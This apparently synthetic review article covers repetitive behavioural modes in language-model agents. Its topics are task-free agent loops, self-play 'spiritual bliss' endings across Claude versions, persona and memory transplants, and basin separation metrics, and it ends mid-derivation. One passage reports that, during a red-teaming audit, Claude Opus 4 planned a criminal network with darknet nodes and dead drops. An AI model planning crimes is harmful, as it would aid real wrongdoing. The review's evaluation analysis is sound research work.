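# Stable repetitive behavioural modes in language models: where they come from and how memory sustains or changes them

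## What is a stable behavioural mode, and what could cause one?

A stable behavioural mode is a recognisable pattern of behaviour that a language model settles into when it runs for some time on its own output. Different models settle into different patterns. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each of them three times. GPT-5 took up projects in every run, designing artefacts in one and building a personal knowledge-management system in another. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in every run.

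The cause could lie in the model, in the text it receives, or in a combination of the two. An operator who wants a different pattern needs to know the cause to decide whether to change the model or edit some files.

### From weights and context to behaviour

A language model reads a stretch of text, called the *context*, and computes a probability, p(next token | context, θ), for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Here θ stands for the *weights*, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same in every conversation with a given model. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token.

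Training has two stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the weights until the model predicts a large body of text well. That text includes writing by or about physicians, villains and conspiracy theorists, so the model learns to write as many different characters. *Post-training* adjusts the same weights further, using sample dialogues and rewards for good answers, until the model reliably writes as an assistant.

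After training, the operator can still change the context. A *system prompt* is the instructions that the operator puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. *Identity text* is the part of the prompt that describes who the model is. In *L3M* (2026), a software framework for agents that extend themselves, a persona consists of three text files: working instructions, a personality, and memories meant to last. The software copies these files to the top of the system prompt each time an agent starts.

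An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs affect what it reads next. In Szeider's loop, software calls the model again as soon as it finishes a response, and that response becomes a private note at the start of the next cycle. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the general case as two equations:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

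In the first, the model π with weights θ takes an input x, whatever the reading procedure R fetches from the memory M, and the current goals g, and produces an action a. In the second, the updating procedure U revises the memory using that action, the environment's response o and any reward r. M has a time index and θ does not, because the memory changes at every step while the weights stay fixed after training.

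*Persistent memory* is stored text that software puts back into the context in later sessions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes two working examples. The agent Hermes keeps long-term information in files called USER.md and MEMORY.md. OpenJarvis can extract facts about the user after each turn, save them to a file and insert the trusted ones into later contexts, up to a default limit of 2,048 tokens. Stored text has no effect until it enters the context. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) describe an agent whose privacy rule is in the memory store but isn't retrieved, so it cannot influence the agent's next action.

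Here, persistent memory means visible, editable text that the agent rereads on every turn. Some researchers instead train memories into the model's weights, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls parametric memory. *Route to Remember* (2026) builds a system that does this, but describes rereading text as the present norm. *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds that changes to weights can survive across sessions, whereas a model's temporary internal caches usually do not.

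### Three tests

A single transcript proves very little, because each token is chosen partly by chance. The pattern has to *recur across independent runs*. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) object that most findings about simulated agent societies come from one run, so they ran the same world of fifty agents ten times. Chance alone can change where a run ends up. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps. In the main setting, two runs of the same prompt that differed only in their random picks ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time.

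Recurrence is also stronger evidence of a stable mode when something varies between the runs. Szeider set the temperature to 0 for GPT-5 and 0.2 for Opus, which left less room for the runs to differ by chance, so three agreeing runs are weaker evidence than they would be at a higher temperature. The projects did differ from run to run, which strengthens the evidence.

The pattern also has to *last within a run*. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, defines this precisely by converting each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A stretch of the run counts as a cluster if each output is similar enough to the one before it and none is too far from the centre of the stretch. A few consecutive violations are allowed, so one odd output does not end the cluster. A loop that enters one cluster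 and stays there is contractive, one that cycles among several is oscillatory, and one that never settles is exploratory.

Finally, the run has to *return to the pattern after a disturbance*. A ball on a flat table and a ball in a bowl both stay still, but only the one in the bowl rolls back after a small push. Kaplanski tested for this by letting a loop settle, inserting foreign text and continuing the loop. Much early movement turned out to be temporary, so the measurements distinguish runs that moved immediately from runs that were still away from their starting cluster at the end. Without the 35% figure as a baseline, ordinary divergence would look like an effect of the inserted text.

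A pattern that passes the first two tests is a *behavioural mode*, or *mode*. A mode that also passes the third is stable in the strict sense. Calling a mode an *attractor* implies that it passes this third test. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state that a process approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The starting points that lead to it form its basin.

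Many studies with "attractor" in the title never test whether a model returns to a pattern after being pushed away from it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate for 20 turns and found that two copies of one model end in a region characteristic of that model, across 20 topics and, in selected settings, across three random seeds. They call these regions "attractor-like", by analogy. When they pair different models, each pushes the other until the last turn, leaving no time for a return. Tacheny uses "attractor" for the centre of a cluster, which can be found without disturbing the model. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) reports that paraphrases of one identity document lie close together in a model's internal activations, and says that its claim is geometric and not dynamical. Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor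 states*, correctly defines attractors as stable patterns that resist perturbation up to a point, but sorts a model's answers from 1,000 conversations into five clusters without perturbing any of them.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text over and over, and found that the output soon alternated between two forms. When they altered 5% of the text after every round, the cycle weakened but survived. They scored how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning an exact match. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. This tests whether the cycle withstands repeated disturbance, which is slightly different from whether it recovers after a single disturbance.

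In this literature, "attractor" often means only that runs tend to end up in the same behaviour. An operator can't tell from this whether one stray document in the context would be enough to end that behaviour.

### Lookalikes

Token loops, in which the wording itself repeats, fall outside the definition. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that began by discussing climbing and ended by sending each other the same sentence about gym grades. The post identifies GPT-5.2's mode as designing systems and procedures, which can continue with new content each time. The boundary between a mode and a loop is sometimes unclear. Copies of another model, OLMo, exchanged farewells in new words but with the same structure turn after turn, and a mode can decay into a loop.

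A bias in a single judgement is different again, because a single judgement has no duration over which a behaviour could last or return. Szeider asked all six models to rate how much experience, if any, lay behind each agent's transcript, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9, a systematic difference. Feedback might build such biases into a mode, but a commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* warns against reading that mode as a preference, since small local tendencies could carry a conversation somewhere the model does not "like" in any fuller sense. Another commenter there doubts that Claude Opus 4.5's claim to have been a human all along was an attractor state. The post's author had seen it once, and it looks more like a slip.

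An assigned role can also explain consistent behaviour. A model told to oppose a policy will argue against it because it was told to. Ko and Geiping tested whether roles explained their results by replacing "supporter" and "opposer" with a neutral "discussant", and the models still separated into their own regions. Identity text makes it harder to distinguish a mode from instructed behaviour, because a persona is also a kind of role. A reasonable rule is to discount whatever the text directly orders. If a persona described as a patient archivist starts building software unprompted, that behaviour could be a mode, and the persona may be one of its causes.

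### Three accounts of the cause

On the first account, *the weights determine the mode*. Pretraining supplies a stock of characters, and post-training makes one the default. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's internal activations contain stable regions, or basins of attraction, each corresponding to a coherent personality. Ko and Geiping relay a related argument that post-training leaves the assistant underspecified, patterns from the training data fill the gaps, and without a human in the conversation the character drifts to whatever training reinforced most. The opening example fits this account, since GPT-5 and Opus had the same instruction but different weights.

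The second is that *identity text and memory determine the mode*. Its premise, from Perrier and Bennett, is that the model retains nothing between calls and sees only its current input, so any lasting identity has to be rebuilt from text stored outside it. Two agents that share a model can differ systematically only through what they read. Much engineering practice relies on a similar idea. *MemoryForge* (2026), for instance, creates a persona by giving a frozen model a synthetic autobiography to draw on. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread assumption that identity sits outside the weights, so that an operator could replace the model and keep the agent.

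Both sides have experimental support, but each study varies only one factor. Ko and Geiping keep the instructions fixed, vary the model, and conclude that the model mainly shapes where a conversation ends up. Tacheny keeps the model fixed, varies the instruction, and concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls the type of loop. Varying one factor can show that it matters, but not whether it matters more than a factor that was held fixed. Tacheny's instructions were also tasks, such as "paraphrase this", and a task is a much more direct order than a description of who the agent is.

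The third account is that *the two interact*, so the effect of a text depends on which model reads it. Kaplanski argues for a version of this in which a loop's stability depends jointly on the model, the rule for what stays in its context, and the size and content of the disturbance. Memory makes the effects of model and text harder to separate because, as Du points out, an agent's decisions determine what it records, and the record then shapes later decisions. A memory file may therefore carry the tendencies of the model that wrote it.

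### Changing one thing at a time

We can tell the accounts apart by changing one component of the agent and holding the others fixed. Kang and colleagues write an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ the external state (identity text, memories, standing rules) and P the task and format. A *model swap* replaces M and keeps Σ and P. A *transplant* keeps M and gives one agent the identity text or memories of another.

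| Change, all else fixed | Weights determine the mode | Identity text and memory determine it | They interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the model | The mode changes to the new model's usual one | The mode stays | Depends on the pairing of model and text |
| Transplant identity text or memory | The mode stays | The recipient takes on the donor's mode | The transplant works on some models and fails on others |

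Kang and colleagues add two controls. They run the unchanged agent twice and count a difference after a swap only if it exceeds the difference between those two runs. They also run each model without the persona and memories. If the new model with the old files behaves more like the new model without them than like the old agent, the weights influence behaviour more than the files do. Their measurements concern compliance with workplace rules, so their design applies more directly to modes than their scores do.

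To detect an interaction between model and text, an experimenter has to test at least two models with at least two texts, in every combination. Suppose that replacing a "philosopher" persona with a "builder" persona raises the share of project-building runs from 10% to 90% on one model and from 10% to 20% on another. The persona's effect is 80 percentage points on the first model and 10 on the second, and the interaction is the 70-point difference. An experimenter who tested only one of these models would have found a large effect or a small one, without learning that the effect depends on the model.

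With memory, it also matters who wrote the text. Alisch and colleagues give each agent a fixed persona and let it write its own memory, then swap either the persona or the memory between saved copies of agents that all run on the same model. The transplanted memories therefore record what the donor agent did. Kang and colleagues instead wrote a short set of memories themselves (in one, the agent refuses a manager who wants to skip a verification step) and gave the same set to every model. This keeps any one model's habits out of the memories, but no agent lived through the events they describe. Szeider notes that when the model is swapped in the middle of a run, the new model continues a conversation its predecessor wrote, so a mode that persists after the swap may still come from the old weights.

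## What do agents do when they are given no task?

An agent's habits are easiest to see when it has no task to hide them. Szeider built an experiment on this idea in September 2025, using six models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results may not carry over to the next generation.

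### The loop and its prompt

An ordinary agent loop ends when the agent finishes its task. Szeider's loop has no task, so each run stopped after ten cycles. In each cycle the model can reason, call tools and write a response. A template then carries the response into the next cycle, with instructions to reflect and make a plan.

The agent had two kinds of tools. One was a key-value memory, where it could store texts under names and later read, list, search or delete them. The other sent a message to a human operator and waited for the answer. The operator replied briefly and could not start a conversation. The agent could not run code or reach the internet. The software compared the agent's successive reflections and warned it when they became too similar, which rarely happened in runs this short.

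The system prompt describes the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that can do what it wants. According to the prompt, the agent exists in cycles, receives its full message and thought history each cycle, and keeps a database of memories. All activity has to come from the agent, which "must proactively choose what to explore". The prompt then says "Enjoy!" and gives technical notes on the tools.

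### Three patterns

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Seven runs showed *systematic production*, in which the agent immediately gave itself a project and worked through it in stages, using terms like requirements and version numbers. Four showed *methodological self-inquiry*, in which the agent formed hypotheses about how it worked and tested them. The other seven showed *recursive conceptualisation*, in which the agent built philosophical theories of its own nature.

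| Model | Temperature | Run A | Run B | Run C | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | Production | Production | Production | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | Production | Production | Production | 0.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | Conceptualisation | Conceptualisation | Conceptualisation | 7.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | Conceptualisation | Self-inquiry | Self-inquiry | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | Conceptualisation | Self-inquiry | Conceptualisation | 5.3 |
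| Grok 4 | 0 | Conceptualisation | Self-inquiry | Production | 2.0 |

o3's run B is a clear case of production. The agent set out to build a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as its subject, because the scent trails that ants lay, called pheromones, have inspired algorithms for finding routes through networks. By cycle 5 it had looked at how those algorithms fail, proposed a "negative pheromone" that repels instead of attracting, and written the idea out as pseudocode. In cycles 6 and 7 it analysed a toy network with two paths, derived conditions under which the algorithm would settle down, and reinterpreted the negative pheromone as a shield against dangerous actions. It then designed an experiment and wrote the Python program for it. Since it had no means of running the program, it spent cycle 10 tracing the code by hand, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

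In run B, Gemini began by asking the operator what its purpose was. The operator answered that it was there to explore without guidance, and the agent chose to explore emergence, the appearance of properties that nobody programmed in. It asked for examples, applied them to itself, and by cycle 7 had merged its notes into a single stored "self-model". Then it tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be to message the operator about predictability, but its first action was to read the self-model from memory. In cycle 10 it predicted only the category of its next action.

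In run A, Opus began examining itself in the first cycle, remarking that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. It considered the Ship of Theseus (is a ship still the same ship once every plank has been replaced?) and decided that its identity was a process, more like a jazz improvisation than a ship. It then moved to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules produce complex patterns, and to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. When the operator challenged the link to Gödel, the agent conceded that it favoured attractive connections over rigorous ones and turned to scientific theories of consciousness and to chaos theory. Near the end, it asked the operator what would count as winning their interaction. The operator replied that mortality ruled out an infinite game, and the agent ended by discussing finitude.

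### Could the uniform models be a coincidence?

Three models, GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1, showed the same pattern in all three runs. Szeider calls this deterministic and offers no significance test, but one is easy to construct. Suppose that the choice of model made no difference. The 18 labels would then be like a shuffled pack of cards, dealt three to a model. A given model could receive any of C(18,3) = 816 sets of three. Of these, C(7,3) = 35 are all production, C(4,3) = 4 are all self-inquiry and C(7,3) = 35 are all conceptualisation. The probability of three identical labels is therefore

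(35 + 4 + 35) / 816 = 74 / 816 ≈ 9%.

We would expect about 0.5 uniform models out of six by chance, but there were three. Only about 1.2% of all possible assignments produce three or more.

So chance is a poor explanation for the table if the labels are right. The labels are open to doubt because Szeider derived the patterns from the same transcripts the patterns were then used to classify, and some runs are borderline. Grok's run C was labelled production, but its project was to engineer emotions as memory functions, and Szeider notes its philosophical undertones. Gemini's run A was labelled conceptualisation, although it turned its insights into a "Generative Hypertext Engine". When six language models later classified the transcripts, they matched the original label 98% of the time for production and 86% for conceptualisation, but only 46% for self-inquiry, which they often labelled conceptualisation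 instead.

Merging the two patterns that the classifiers confused leaves 7 production runs and 11 inward-looking ones. Under random assignment, the probability that a given model is uniform rises to (35 + 165) / 816, or about 25%, and the expected number of uniform models rises to 1.5. Five of the six models, all except Grok, are now uniform, which would happen by chance in about 0.6% of cases. Merging is also an after-the-fact choice, but the result suggests that the difference between building things and examining oneself is real, even if the three-way division is unreliable.

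The calculation shows that the models differ, but we can infer much less about any one model from only three runs. A model that took up projects only 37% of the time would still do so in all three runs about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so "deterministic" is too strong a word.

Low temperatures cannot fully explain why runs agreed, since Grok ran at temperature 0 and still produced all three patterns. Other settings also differed between models, such as the maximum response length, which was 1,200 tokens for Sonnet and 4,096 for Opus, so the experiment compares models together with their settings.

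### What the prompt, the operator and the memory may have added

The agents in the experiment had a good deal to react to. Szeider (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in a lecture on the experiment titled *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, that with no task, goal or audience, whatever emerges comes from the model.

The prompt can help explain why the agents showed this range of behaviours, but it cannot alone explain why GPT-5 and Opus differed, because every model received the same one. It describes the agent's own odd existence, in cycles and with a database of memories, which is a ready topic for philosophy. The instruction to choose proactively rules out waiting, and a template for reflection and plans will tend to produce both. The agents also could not run code or browse, so they had little to do except think, take notes and ask questions.

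Operator replies also influenced what the agents did. Gemini's run B took its purpose from an operator's answer, and Opus's run A changed direction twice after hearing from the operator. A follow-up experiment disabled the message tool in 18 more runs of the same six models. Self-inquiry disappeared, and the runs that would have shown it fell into the other two patterns. Self-inquiry seems to have depended on having someone to talk to, so the weights probably don't produce it on their own.

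The operator's challenge to Opus is also the closest the study comes to a deliberate disturbance. The agent dropped the argument about Gödel and changed its method, but kept its own consciousness as the subject, as one would expect of a stable mode. However, this was one exchange in one run, and Szeider did not set out to test whether agents return to a pattern.

The effect of memory is harder to assess, because every run had it. Opus ended its runs with an average of 31.7 stored entries, o3 with 10.7 and Grok with 5.7. Since o3 was as uniform as Opus with a third of the entries, heavy use of memory does not look necessary for a uniform pattern, though a comparison of six models cannot settle that. In Gemini's run B, the stored text clearly did affect behaviour, because reading it broke the agent's prediction.

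To find out what memory contributes, an experimenter would have to cut back the agent's history and compare runs with and without the stored notes. Removing the memory tool alone would not be enough, because the agent also received its full history in every cycle, so anything it had written to memory during the run was already in its context.

### The same freedom in other surroundings

Several later studies also left agents without a task, but used other models, prompts and tools. None repeats Szeider's loop exactly, and their results are mixed on how far the finding generalises.

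Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, ran ten models, most of them open-weight. Each agent worked in a folder of files, where it could read and write files, run restricted Python or end the run. It had no memory database and no operator. Some folders were almost empty, while others held the invented records of a public service, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's ward plan. Three prompts left the agent free: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." At a temperature of 0.7, each model had 75 free runs in the almost empty folder and 180 in the folders with records, far more than Szeider's three.

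The typical agent in the folders with records listed directories, read the records and then read them again. Most agents neither built anything nor philosophised. In 80% of the free runs with records, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. Agents produced a file or a self-chosen task in only 18.7% of these runs, compared with 16.0% in the almost empty folder. In about a third of the runs with records, the agent said it needed an instruction but, having no way to ask for one, carried on reading.

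Aimless re-reading is therefore something models do without a task, in addition to Szeider's three patterns. Two differences between the studies probably matter: many of the ten models are small, and none of the three prompts tells the agent that all activity must come from it. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a qualitative study of an agent that sets its own tasks and keeps knowledge between runs, also found that the agent was sensitive to prompt design and tended to invent the same tasks repeatedly. That agent could not form a representation of itself, in contrast to Opus's discussion of the Ship of Theseus.

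Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both Szeider's experiment and Kozachek and Srivastava's. In Szeider's loop, it developed a vocabulary for its own experience in one run and conducted what it called first-person cognitive science in another. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, where the files were public-service records, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt, the tools, the settings or the files, and a model evidently does not have one mode that appears wherever it is left alone.

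But the models kept some of their differences when the surroundings changed. Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, produced something in 98.7% of its free runs in the almost empty folder and 90.0% in the folders with records, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 0% and 0.6%. Ranked by how often they produced something, the ten models came in a similar order in both settings, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders. Individual rates still changed considerably. Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% to 32.2% when there were records to work on, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. File-reading rates were only weakly correlated between the two settings, at 0.19, although the almost empty folder had only two files to count.

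Some models produced a lot without building projects like o3's. Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as files containing a generic template, in about half of all its free runs with records. In one run, Llama spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories, created four empty directories and wrote the same trivial file three times.

Kozachek and Srivastava also tested whether the behaviour depends on the exact wording of the prompt, which Szeider could not do with a single prompt. They gave two models four rewordings of the free prompts, in 320 runs. Llama never wrote a file with checkable content under any of them, and when Qwen2.5-7B wrote something, it agreed with the records. But the share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the wording and the folder. In the almost empty folder, rewording also reduced one model's attempts to test the limits of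 its environment from about three turns per run to almost none. Wording seems to affect how often a model does something more than what kind of thing it does.

They also repeated one of the free conditions with all ten models, and the most frequent outcome stayed the same for nine of them. In the repeat, they had to replace Claude Sonnet 4, which their provider no longer served, with Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who wants to rerun Szeider's experiment will have the same problem.

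### Writing, building and running for longer

Whether an agent philosophises in its free time may depend on whether it has tools. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models free time in two settings, at a temperature of 1.0. In one, each model wrote 20 essays on anything it liked. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. The models diverged in the other setting, where each had 20 sessions of up to ten turns with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as Mandelbrot sets and the Game of Life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early.

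If most models turn contemplative when they can only write, then Opus's philosophising in Szeider's text-only loop is close to ordinary behaviour, and the result that needs explaining is that GPT-5 and o3 kept building. We also can't conclude from the newer Opus's pictures that Anthropic trained the philosophy out of it, because the tools had changed along with the model. The prompts differed between the two settings as well, so the tools may not account for all of the divergence.

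Each of Wang and colleagues' sessions started in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment with nothing left over from earlier sessions, but the models still differed from one another. Models can therefore differ in the activities they choose without persistent memory, at least over ten turns. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) supports this. It gave minimal, topic-neutral prompts to four families of models and found that even their degenerate text, the output in which generation breaks down, had patterns characteristic of each family.

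Over longer runs, stored work begins to affect what agents do. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave coding agents a clean computer, no goal and 42 iterations. In each iteration, the agent chose a new goal based on what the previous one had left behind. Claude built the Game of Life and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. Ou wiped everything and started again several times, and each agent returned to the same theme, though Claude sometimes switched programming language. When Ou added a line of guidance to spend about 80% of the effort on consolidating and 20% on exploring, Claude kept the same subject but went deeper into the mathematics of cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life, instead of adding shallow features.

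These experiments are informal. Ou did not control the temperature systematically or compare model versions, and concedes that a computer with a terminal makes writing code an obvious choice. The restarts are still informative, because an agent on a clean machine has no earlier project to continue. When it picks the same theme again, the cause must be the model, the instructions or the type of environment.

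The persistence of a theme through 42 iterations is weaker evidence about the model, because after the first iteration the disk holds a half-finished Game of Life, and almost any coding agent that finds one will tend to work on it. To separate the model's inclination from the effect of the files, one would have to give Claude's unfinished program to Codex, or delete the program halfway through the run and see whether Claude writes it again.

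## Where do conversations between two models end up?

When two copies of the same model are left to talk to each other, they often end up in the same kind of conversation in run after run. Researchers call this setup *self-play*. It is simpler than the agent loops described above because it usually involves no files, tools or operator. Each copy reads a short opening instruction and the conversation so far.

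### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known case is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results of this self-play test in May 2025 in the model's system card, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at growing length, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to themes like cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words and emoji, and sometimes the copies sent each other only blank space to stand for silence. Much of this resembled Buddhism, though the copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings. Anthropic calls the pattern the "spiritual bliss"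 attractor state and reports that it did not train the model to behave this way. Ko and Geiping relay one proposed explanation, which is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth.

Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, about 54 times on average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total, so that average does not describe a typical conversation. The theme recurs across runs, but the most extreme transcripts are unusual even for Opus 4.

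The last stage, bliss, seems to need a conversation that neither copy can leave. When Anthropic allowed the copies of Opus 4 to end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, which is less than a quarter of the length of a 30-turn conversation. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence.

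Opus 4 also reached the blissful state in tests with other purposes. In Anthropic's automated evaluations, which gave it a specific and sometimes harmful task or role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and dead drops. It later wrote that the system had only ever meant to help people grow, and it ended in short lines of Zen vocabulary. The state probably has a wide basin, since the model reached it from such a distant starting point.

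The auditor may have contributed to this pattern, however. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the auditor used three months later was built on Claude Opus 4. If the auditor used in May was too, these evaluations were also partly self-play. Anthropic also does not report interrupting a conversation that had reached bliss to see whether it would return to that state. Opus 4's pattern recurs, but nobody has shown that it is an attractor in the strict sense.

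### The same test on new weights

Every new Claude model has new weights, so running the same test on each one is a natural experiment, in effect a model swap.

Anthropic reported no self-play test for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. It looked for unprompted spiritual declarations in 1,160 audit transcripts per model, each 24 to 64 turns long, and found them rare, with no clear change from Opus 4. This is hard to reconcile with the 13% from three months earlier, since both evaluations included Opus 4. But Anthropic had updated the auditor and the scoring between the two, and it warns that absolute scores depend heavily on which scenarios the auditor runs.

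In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview directly compared several models. Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns for each model, all opening with a variation on the instruction that the model may act freely.

| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
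| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular discussion of being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending disappears in every model from the 4.5 generation onward. This is fairly strong evidence, because if a model still ended in bliss 1.5% of the time, a sample of 200 conversations would miss it only about one time in twenty. The 32% for Opus 4.1 is lower than the "most" that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4, but the two are not directly comparable, because the later count covers a specific ending, with long runs of capital-letter affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and the earlier one covers spiritual themes in general.

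The figures overstate the change in topics. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview typically opens by asking the other copy what its experience is like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. Opus 4 opened with much the same question. Anthropic presents Mythos Preview's opening as an example of uncertainty and Opus 4's as an example of interest in consciousness, so part of the drop comes from how one separates these two related topics.

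The endings differ more clearly between models. Copies of Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, copies of Mythos Preview used 37, and copies of Opus 4.5 used 0.2. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it together, and then said goodbye over and over, each promising to let the other have the last word. Exchanges of single emoji are only token loops, whereas the Mythos Preview copies stay coherent as they say goodbye and keep adding new thoughts about the difficulty of stopping.

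The set-up and the weights each seem to explain part of this. Thirty compulsory turns are more than these conversations need, so the models have to fill the remaining turns, and the weights influence what they fill them with. Anthropic changes many things from one model to the next, so the comparison cannot show which part of training removed the blissful ending. Anthropic is unsure whether to call the differences personalities or trained habits of style.

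Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 both favoured consciousness as a topic in self-play, and both also examined themselves in all three of their runs in Szeider's single-agent loop. For these two models, the theme can appear without a second copy.

Later system cards contain less on the subject. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), and Claude Opus 5 (July) list no section on self-play. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes an indirect measure. Auditor models conducted more than 4,000 investigations of each model, and Anthropic scored the investigations for, among other things, unprompted prayer, mantras and pronouncements about the cosmos. The scores did not differ meaningfully between models.

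We can infer little from that result about how two copies of Mythos 5.1 would end a conversation. Opus 4.1 also made few spiritual declarations when an auditor questioned it, but it still ended almost a third of its self-play conversations in bliss.

### Informal reports on other models

Much of what people say about self-play endings in other companies' models comes from informal catalogues. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* collects several, including GPT-5.2's system-building and OLMo's endless farewells. The farewells resemble Mythos Preview's, although different developers trained the two models. Perhaps some endings arise mainly because two polite assistants are in a conversation that neither can end.

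Bricknell, also in a forum post, reported clusters of DeepSeek-V3 answers, and Ko and Geiping note that the conversation a model starts from predicts which cluster it falls into. A model may therefore have several end states, depending on the opening text, and a catalogue that lists only one per model could miss the others.

When Anthropic states that other Claude models also reach spiritual bliss, in settings beyond its own experiments, it too cites users' posts on X. Such reports are useful for finding patterns worth testing properly, but they are poor evidence of how often those patterns occur, because people tend to post strange transcripts rather than dull ones.

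### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping's 20-turn debates are more systematic and also pair models from different developers, an arrangement called *mixed play*. The 20 topics were controversial questions of social and public policy. Each debate opened with a neutral statement, and the supporter and the opposer each had reasons from ProCon.org.

The mixed debates used seven models, most of them small: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 ran only in self-play, and for only ten turns, because of its cost.

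To compare responses, Ko and Geiping turned each one into an embedding of 384 numbers. Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so two models debating one topic would look more alike than one model debating two. They therefore subtracted the average embedding for the topic from each response:

x = e − (average of all e on the same topic)

This subtraction leaves the difference between a response and the typical response on that topic. A model's endpoint in a debate is the embedding of its final response after the subtraction.

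The self-play debates began close together and moved apart over the 20 turns, with each model heading for its own part of the space. To measure how separate these regions are, Ko and Geiping define a *basin separation score*. Let W(A) be the spread of model A's endpoints, meaning their average squared distance from their centre μ_A. Let d²(A,B) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The score compares the distance to the nearest other model with A's own spread:

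S_basin(A) = min over B ≠ A of d²(A,B) / W(A)

Every model scored above 1. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that the groups of endpoints are separate, because the nearest other group is farther away than the model's own spread. Gemini Flash scored 4.08, Qwen 2.39, Haiku 2.31, GPT-4o mini 2.05, Opus 1.84, GPT-4.1 nano 1.81, Grok 1.55 and Nemotron 1.50.

Unfortunately, the score cannot fall below 1, whatever the models do. The average squared distance between two groups of points always breaks down into three parts:

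d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Dividing by W(A) gives

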